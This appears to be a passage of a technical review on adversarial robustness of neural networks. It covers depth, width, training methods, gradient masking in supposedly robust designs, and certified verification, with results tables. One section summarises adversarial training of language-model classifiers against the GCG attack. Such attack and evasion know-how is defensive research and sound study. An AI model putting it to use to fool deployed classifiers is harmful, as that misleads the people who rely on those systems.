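| DenseNet-121 | 121 | 7.0 million | 86.1% | 50.3% |

The shallowest network, VGG-11, was the least robust by about 10 points, although it has more parameters than the deepest one. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap. Under attack, VGG-11 still correctly classified 51% of the images it had classified correctly without attack, compared with 58% for DenseNet-121. The comparison shows that a shallow network can be clearly less robust than a deep one of similar size under a strong attack. It cannot show that depth caused the difference, because the designs differ in other ways, including VGG-11's lack of skip connections.

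Narrowing the last stage of VGG-11 and DenseNet-121 raised their AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 and 0.2 points. Huang and colleagues also report a gain of 0.6 points for a network designed by automated search, but the AutoAttack figures for the narrowed version of that network are identical to those for the narrowed DenseNet-121, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

### Width and the strength of regularisation

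Comparisons between network sizes can also mislead if every network trains with the same settings. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied λ, the weight that training gives to perturbation stability relative to clean accuracy. At the same λ, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but lower stability, and could be less robust overall.

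A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a narrow network classifies 82% of clean images correctly and still classifies 66% of those correctly under attack, while for a wide network the figures are 87% and 61%. Multiplying each pair gives robust accuracies of 54.1% and 53.1%, so the wide network is slightly less accurate under attack despite its higher clean accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also derived the loss of stability theoretically for lazily trained networks. They advise increasing λ for wider networks. Researchers often tune λ on a small network to save time and then reuse it on a large one, which can make the large network look worse than it would with a λ tuned for it.

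The same problem could affect comparisons of depth. Huang and colleagues trained all 125 networks with the same learning rate, schedule and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Standard adversarial training has no λ, but weight decay also limits how sensitive a network becomes. If the largest networks needed more of it, their low scores partly reflect unsuitable settings. To counter the instability of wide networks, Wu and colleagues regularise the whole network more strongly, while Huang and colleagues narrow its last stage.

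### Compact networks and better training

*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much robustness a fairly shallow network can gain without extra layers. The method starts with ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and eight residual blocks. It reduces the width inside each block to a quarter of normal, then widens one block at a time during adversarial training. Each step multiplies a block's inner width by about 1.15, so ten steps restore its normal size. New channels start with output weights of zero, so adding them does not immediately change the network's predictions.

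At each step, the method estimates how many independent directions each block's outputs span on adversarial images, divides that number by the block's current inner width, and widens the block with the highest ratio. The resulting network has uneven widths, as in Huang and colleagues' design, but they are determined during training.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. "Stabilised" training adds a loss term that favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

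| Training | Parameters relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 100% | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Guided widening only | 75% | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| Stabilised training only | 100% | 81.7% | 56.1% |
| Stabilised, widened in a fixed order | 100% | 82.5% | 56.5% |
| GRAPE: stabilised and guided | 79% | 82.4% | 56.9% |

GRAPE improves on standard adversarial training by 5.2 points, of which 4.4 come from stabilised training alone. Widening the network gradually and choosing where to widen together add less than a point, but they also reduce the number of parameters by a fifth. Ye and colleagues have not yet confirmed the result with a stronger attack, and they name AutoAttack as a next step.

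These 18-layer networks score slightly higher than the 68-million-parameter WRN-34-R, which reached 55.4% under 20-step PGD after standard adversarial training. The attacks may differ in detail, but the comparison suggests that a better training procedure can make up for a large difference in size and depth. It does not show that shallowness helps, because the deeper network would probably benefit from the same procedure.

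Adversarial training can also fail for reasons unrelated to a network's depth. Because PGD takes a lot of computation, some researchers train with single-step attacks, but the network may then suddenly lose its resistance to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, cite an example from de Jorge and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-50 with FGSM on ImageNet. The network kept 25.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255 but only 0.08% with a budget of 6/255, although its clean accuracy was almost the same.

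Mehouachi and Jabari link the collapse to gradients that concentrate on a few pixels. Their measure is

PR₁ = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )²,

where g is the input gradient, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute components and ‖g‖₂ is its length. PR₁ equals the number of inputs d if all components are equally large, and 1 if only one of them is nonzero. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, so its direction matches the gradient's well only when PR₁ is large. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is √(PR₁/d). For a CIFAR-10 image with a PR₁ of 300, the angle is 72 degrees. In their experiments, PR₁ dropped sharply when catastrophic overfitting began.

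Their variant of FGSM, which adapts to this concentration, kept 19.8% accuracy at 6/255. They did not compare depths, but such collapses are a risk for studies that do. If two networks of different depths are trained with a single-step attack and only one collapses, the huge difference in robust accuracy will be a poor measure of what each depth can achieve.

### Larger models and more data

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study in which Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with large sets of synthetic images. Robust accuracy rose with both model size and the amount of data, but levelled off near 90%. Better synthetic images made training more efficient, and poor ones limited the benefit of scale.

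The ceiling exists partly because some perturbed images also fool people. A perturbation within the budget can occasionally change an image so much that its original label is no longer clearly right. A network should not be expected to recover that label, so perfect robust accuracy is the wrong target at that budget. Zimmerli and colleagues also cite Singh, Croce and Hein, who found that larger models were generally more robust to L∞ attacks on ImageNet when tested with AutoAttack.

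Public rankings show the same tendency, but they are poor evidence about depth. RobustBench, the best-known ranking, tests models with AutoAttack by default. Huang and colleagues reproduced a 2021 AutoAttack leaderboard of CIFAR-10 models trained with additional data, and some of its entries appear below.

| Network | Layers | Width factor | Parameters | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
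| WRN-70-16 (Gowal and colleagues) | 70 | 16 | 267 million | 65.9% |
| WRN-34-R with weight averaging | 34 | 20-20-8 | 68 million | 62.5% |
| WRN-34-15 (Wu and colleagues) | 34 | 15 | 104 million | 60.7% |
| WRN-28-10, best of four entries | 28 | 10 | 36 million | 60.0% |
| WRN-28-10, worst of four entries | 28 | 10 | 36 million | 56.3% |

The leading network was the deepest, but it was also the largest, and its developers had improved the training. Four entries shared a 28-layer architecture but differed by 3.7 points, more than the gap between the best of them and WRN-34-R, which has nearly twice as many parameters.

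### Size and attacks that ignore the network

Zimmerli and colleagues' own experiments measure the effect of model size. They tested 36 image classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and found that attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, but when the researchers separated the two effects, size still accounted for 12.5 points per tenfold increase and data for only 0.5.

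The success rate in this result is an average over six categories of altered images: random changes in colour and contrast, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image, changes to objects in the scene, common corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same objects. None of the attacks uses the network's gradient or has a perturbation budget. The alterations would be the same for any network, whereas a gradient-based attack looks for the worst change within a small distance of an image.

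Resistance to such changes is weak evidence of how far away the nearest adversarial input is. A typical ImageNet classifier has roughly 150,000 inputs, so the gradient's component along a random direction is only about 1/388 of its full length. A network can therefore tolerate large changes made without knowledge of its weights and still have a decision boundary very close to the image. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest testing whether their scaling trends hold under gradient-based attacks.

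Their training experiments show how narrow this kind of robustness can be. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers further on images with geometric masks, and the networks learned to handle new mask shapes, sizes and rotations, but not unfamiliar colours. If this resistance does not carry over to masks of another colour, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to PGD. The 36 models also differ in design, training method and data, so the trend with size would not isolate the effect of depth even for the alterations they tested.

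### Language models

The evidence for language models concerns total size, and in the families that researchers usually compare, larger models tend to have both more layers and wider ones. According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary of a study by Howe and colleagues, larger language models without a defence are not consistently more robust. For a model of fixed size, extra computation currently helps the attacker more than the defender, but larger models make better use of adversarial training.

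In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the public data from that study using a preregistered method. Howe and colleagues had adversarially trained text classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, based on the Pythia language models. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose which pieces of text to change. Canale calculated how much computation each classifier needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% and keep it there without losing more than 2 points of clean accuracy.

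On the main task, spam detection, the computation grew in proportion to N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78), where N is the number of parameters. The largest classifier has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest but needed only about 33 times as much computation. As a share of the computation originally used to train the language model, this computation fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

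The exponent may be too low, because the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest model had 60 rounds of adversarial training, during which the attack slowly grew stronger, and the largest had five. The small models' training therefore probably used more compute than necessary. The four smallest sizes all had the same procedure, but the exponent for those sizes alone has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be useful.

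The choice of training attack again mattered more than size. When Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against a weaker attack that tries random pieces of text, none of the eight sizes reached the target of 10% attack success under GCG on any of the four tasks. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

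## Architectures said to be robust by design, under adaptive attacks and certificates

Some researchers have reported networks whose structure makes them resist adversarial perturbations with little or no adversarial training. The three designs below did well under standard attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of about 8/255. Attacks suited to each design removed most or all of that robustness.

### Neural ordinary differential equations

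A residual block adds a correction to its input, x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k). This is one step of size 1 in the simplest numerical method for solving the differential equation dx/dt = f(x). A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces the residual block with this equation and uses a numerical solver to compute the output. Each solver step acts like one or more layers, and an adaptive solver sets the number and size of the steps during the computation.

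Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, arranged the weights of a neural ODE so that the equation is stable, meaning that two sufficiently close inputs stay close however long the equation runs. Their stability theorem does not establish whether perturbations within the attacker's budget are small enough for this guarantee to apply. It also assumes a small positive damping term, which the experiments set to zero. They also expected their networks to benefit from depth, because a neural ODE is the limit of a very deep residual network.

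They replaced the first layer of a 10-layer residual network with such a block and trained the network without adversarial examples. It classified 91.6% of clean images correctly and 62.4% under 20 steps of PGD. The same residual network without the block, adversarially trained with TRADES, had 76.3% clean accuracy and 45.2% under PGD. The ODE network's accuracy fell to 55.4% under 1,000 steps of PGD.

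The robustness came from the solver. When Huang, Yu and colleagues trained versions with two fixed-step solvers, clean accuracy stayed above 92% but accuracy under PGD was zero. An adaptive solver adjusts its steps to the input, so its computation shifts slightly as the attack changes the image. They conclude that these shifts distort the gradient the attack follows. Allowing the solver a larger numerical error made the shifts larger, and accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 63.9% to 71.2%.

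The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the gap between logits, reduced the accuracy of the 62.4% ODE network to zero, and a gradient-free attack left it at 11.7%. The same gradient-free attack was much weaker than PGD against the network trained with TRADES, leaving it at 66.0%, so its success against the ODE network is a clear sign of gradient masking.

### A front end with a skip connection

Ordinary layers can mask gradients as thoroughly as adaptive solvers do. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small convolutional network, originally designed to remove noise from images, in front of an already trained classifier. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, using a tiny learning rate and at most one pass through the data. Every step in the front end has a derivative, and it includes a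 skip connection and batch normalization, which normally keep gradients usable.

An 18-layer residual network with the front end added kept its clean accuracy of 91% and was still 88% accurate under 50-step PGD with five restarts. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 75%. But because the front end barely changes the image, an attacker can ignore it when computing gradients, and doing so reduced accuracy to zero. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, reduced accuracy to 1%, so the full AutoAttack would have shown that this network was not robust.

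It did not expose the weakness of a randomised version. Boytsov and colleagues combined three such models and chose one at random for each query, which makes it hard to determine in a gradient-free attack whether a change to the input has helped. With vision transformers as the classifiers, the ensemble's accuracy was 96% on clean images and 74% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, extended with Square Attack. An attack that ignored the front ends reduced accuracy to 1%.

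They presented these models as a warning about evaluation, not as a defence. It remains unclear why the front end masks gradients so strongly. They checked for numerical errors, and the protected models' accuracy did not reach zero even when the attack could change every pixel to any value.

They also added front ends to classifiers that were already adversarially trained. The table shows results for randomised ensembles on 500 CIFAR-10 images, attacked at 8/255. For the last column, they computed the perturbations without the front end and applied them to the whole model.

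| Budget used to train the classifier | Clean accuracy | Extended AutoAttack | Transferred perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack gives the wrong robustness ranking for the three ensembles. The classifier trained on the smallest perturbations looks the most robust, but it is the easiest to fool when the attack avoids the front end. The robustness that remains under that attack comes from adversarial training, and it increases with the size of the perturbations used in training.

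### Predictions from intermediate layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) that a perturbation made to fool a whole network often does not fool a simple classifier that reads one of the network's intermediate layers. Such a classifier and the layers before it are in effect a shallower network. Their defence adds classifiers to several layers of a 152-layer residual network and combines their predictions. It also feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions.

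The defence combines the predictions by rescaling the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then taking a high-ranking score, but not the highest, for each class. Without adversarial training, its reported accuracy under AutoAttack was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence using its released code. On CIFAR-10, it had 88.9% clean accuracy and 61.8% under AutoAttack. The 72% figure came from a larger setup whose models were not public. Running PGD for 500 steps was enough to lower accuracy to 54.0%.

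The random noise made the loss extremely jagged, and the rule for combining predictions masked the gradient further. Replacing that rule with a plain average during the attack, then applying the perturbations to the real defence, reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the noise and strengthening the attack in other ways reduced it to 10.9%, and to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These results are for 100 test images. They include the correction of a bug in an early version of the re-evaluation, which had allowed perturbations ten times too large.

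The defence had looked convincing because its accuracy under AutoAttack was high but believable, and because unrestricted attacks on it produced images that resembled the target class, as they do for many robust networks. Zhang and colleagues point out that such interpretable perturbations do not imply robustness.

Perturbations aimed at the final layer do transfer poorly to earlier layers, as observed. This does not show that the shallower classifiers are robust, because an attacker who knows about them can target all of them together.

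### Architectural gains that survived

Some gains from architecture do remain under stronger tests, although they are smaller or come with lower clean accuracy. For example, narrowing the last stage of a wide residual network, discussed in the previous section, added 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack, on top of adversarial training.

A larger gain comes from limiting how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes BRONet, a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.6% on clean images, 68.8% under an L∞ attack at 2/255, and 21.0% at 8/255, where an ordinary network normally falls to about zero.

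BRONet also has certificates, which guarantee that 42.5% of test images are classified correctly under every perturbation with an L2 length of up to 108/255. On CIFAR-10, this covers every L∞ perturbation of up to about 1.95/255, because changing all 3,072 inputs by that much gives an L2 length of 108/255. If the certificates are correct, a better attack cannot lower this guaranteed accuracy.

### Exact verification of ReLU networks

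An optimisation program can verify a small ReLU network exactly by minimising the correct class's score minus a rival's over all inputs within the perturbation budget. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the original input is certified robust. If it isn't positive for some rival, the input that attains that minimum is adversarial.

The ReLU units cause the difficulty, since everything else in the network is linear. Suppose a unit receives z and outputs y = max(0, z), and that z must lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u for all allowed inputs. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and y = z, and if u is at most zero, the unit is always off and y = 0. In either case, a linear equation describes the unit exactly.

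If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided. The program then adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. This is called mixed-integer programming because some variables are continuous and others must be whole numbers.

With k undecided units, there are up to 2^k combinations to consider. The five-layer intrusion detector discussed earlier has 896 hidden units. If 1% of them are undecided, those 9 units have 512 combinations, while 10%, or 90 units, would have about 10²⁷. Solvers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but in the worst case the computation still grows exponentially. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that modern verifiers first compute approximate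 bounds that take little computation, then split the problem into smaller cases when those bounds are inconclusive.

Depth makes more units undecided because the bounds l and u get looser from layer to layer. They are exact in the first layer, where each z is a linear function of the inputs, but in later layers they are computed from the bounds on earlier ones. A network with one hidden layer avoids this problem, which is one reason the one-layer intrusion detector should be easy to verify.

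### How interval bounds loosen with depth

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation to find the bounds. It tracks a separate range for each unit. Suppose two inputs can each vary by ε in either direction, and a layer computes their sum and their difference. Both results can vary by 2ε. If the next layer adds them, the second input cancels and the output is twice the first input, so it can vary by only 2ε. IBP doesn't account for the cancellation and gives 4ε.

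Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define tightness as the ratio of the true range to the IBP range, which is 0.5 here. They proved that in a two-layer linear network with random weights and d hidden units, tightness is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 units. With L layers, it is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋, which is less than 0.0002 for six layers of at least 500 units. Tightness therefore falls exponentially with depth but only as the inverse square root of width. Experiments with random ReLU networks showed the same pattern.

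Training can tighten the bounds. IBP training minimises the worst loss that the intervals allow, instead of the loss on an adversarial input found by PGD. On a four-layer convolutional network at a perturbation radius of 2/255, IBP training gave a tightness of 0.80, compared with 0.001 for PGD training. But its clean accuracy was lower, at 63.0% compared with 81.2%, because tight intervals require the weights to follow restrictive sign patterns.

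Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of training images that interval bound propagation (IBP) could certify as robust. This certified accuracy rose up to seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks should be able to fit the training data better. Widening the seven-layer network up to 16 times kept raising certified accuracy, with diminishing returns.

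Wider networks also tended to do slightly better on test images. Doubling the width of the seven-layer network raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.8% to 63.3% under SABR, a training method that propagates smaller intervals than IBP. At 8/255, it raised certified accuracy from 34.1% to 35.0% with SABR but lowered it from 34.2% to 34.0% with plain IBP.

More precise bounding methods can also become looser on deeper networks. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) tested one on adversarially trained MNIST networks with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 units. Without bounds on the individual units, the method became loose beyond six layers. Adding those bounds kept it much tighter than a standard linear method at every depth tested. The networks were unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from the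 verification.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid this search. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too, and the certified L2 radius is the margin divided by √2.

Suppose a network with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1 gives an image scores of 1.10, 0.50 and 0.20. The margin between the top two scores is 0.60, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.60/√2 = 0.424, or about 108/255. Adding more layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not weaken the guarantee for a given margin.

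Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary 56-layer residual network with a Lipschitz-constrained one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 removes it. For the constrained network, a margin of only 0.34 is enough to certify that no perturbation shorter than 0.24 changes the prediction.

Designers usually keep a layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 by making its weight matrix orthogonal, so that multiplying a vector by it doesn't change the vector's length. One method trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights, which is always orthogonal. Another starts with orthogonal weights and restricts each training step to keep them orthogonal. Adding a penalty for non-orthogonal weights is simpler but only approximately enforces the limit.

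Adding layers to these networks can make the gradient vanish, because a layer that cannot magnify changes can still shrink them, as ReLU does. This weakens the training signal and makes the scores too flat to produce wide margins. Many constrained networks therefore use activations that preserve length, such as sorting a group of values or taking absolute values. Skip connections are another solution. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant.

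These certificates can be wrong if the software that computes them has errors. A common way to calculate a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the reference code for one certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial inputs existed within that distance.

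### Depth and size of the best certified models

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) achieved the highest certified accuracies in most of its comparisons, using networks with 32 blocks and up to 2 billion parameters. Each block multiplies the channels by orthogonal matrices and shifts some of them by one position, so information can spread across the image without convolutions. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet on CIFAR-10.

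| Model | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified, L2 36/255 | Certified, L2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 32 blocks | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 32 blocks | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet layers | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 32 blocks | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

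AOL, an older network trained without generated images, had a certified accuracy of 49.0% at a radius of 108/255, higher than either model, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%. Generated images made a larger difference than architecture, adding 12 percentage points of certified accuracy at that radius for networks with BRONet's layers.

On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255. A separately trained version certified 22.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. A radius of 1 is still a small perturbation for ImageNet, since spreading it evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by about 0.66/255.

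Hu and colleagues also varied depth on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. They tried networks with a fixed width of 2,048 channels, so deeper ones had more parameters, and networks with a fixed total of about 1 billion parameters, so deeper ones were narrower.

| Blocks | Clean, fixed width | Certified, fixed width | Clean, fixed parameters | Certified, fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
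| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% | 50.1% | 28.9% |

At a fixed width, certified accuracy rose by 4.5 points from 8 blocks to 64 and then levelled off. At a fixed parameter count, 32 blocks did best, but the best and worst depths differed by only 1.4 points. That difference may be too small to interpret, because the networks in the last row differ by 2.1 points despite having the same depth and width (128 blocks and 2,048 channels). The results suggest that depth made little difference at a fixed size and that shallow networks had no advantage.

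For L∞ perturbations, the best certified networks are often much shallower. Certified training often uses seven-layer ReLU networks, and the BRONet paper lists results of 62.7% at 2/255 and 35.3% at 8/255 for methods of this kind. Melis and colleagues combine IBP with training the network to match the predictions of an adversarially trained one, and they report a new state of the art on several benchmarks for ReLU networks. However, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods have the best results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

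### Easier to verify or harder to fool

Shallow ReLU networks dominate certified training mainly because they are easier to verify. Interval bounds loosen with depth because of how the verification method works, even if the deeper network is no easier to fool. Lipschitz-constrained networks do not have this problem, and the best of them are deep.

One IBP-trained network kept 35.4% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and verification certified 35.3%, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. Adversarially trained networks with 34 layers keep about 49% under AutoAttack at the same budget, and Brau and colleagues put the best result at 74%. These figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, but no known attack lowers them to 35%. Melis and colleagues note that such networks are generally hard to certify, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence that an adversarial input exists.

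Certificates can still prove a shallow network more robust than a deep one if the shallow network's certified accuracy exceeds the deep network's accuracy under attack, as suggested earlier for intrusion detectors. The IBP-trained network has a certified accuracy of 35.3%, while deep, ordinarily trained classifiers keep almost no accuracy under attack at 8/255. But these networks differ in training as well as depth, so the comparison does not show that having fewer layers caused the greater robustness.
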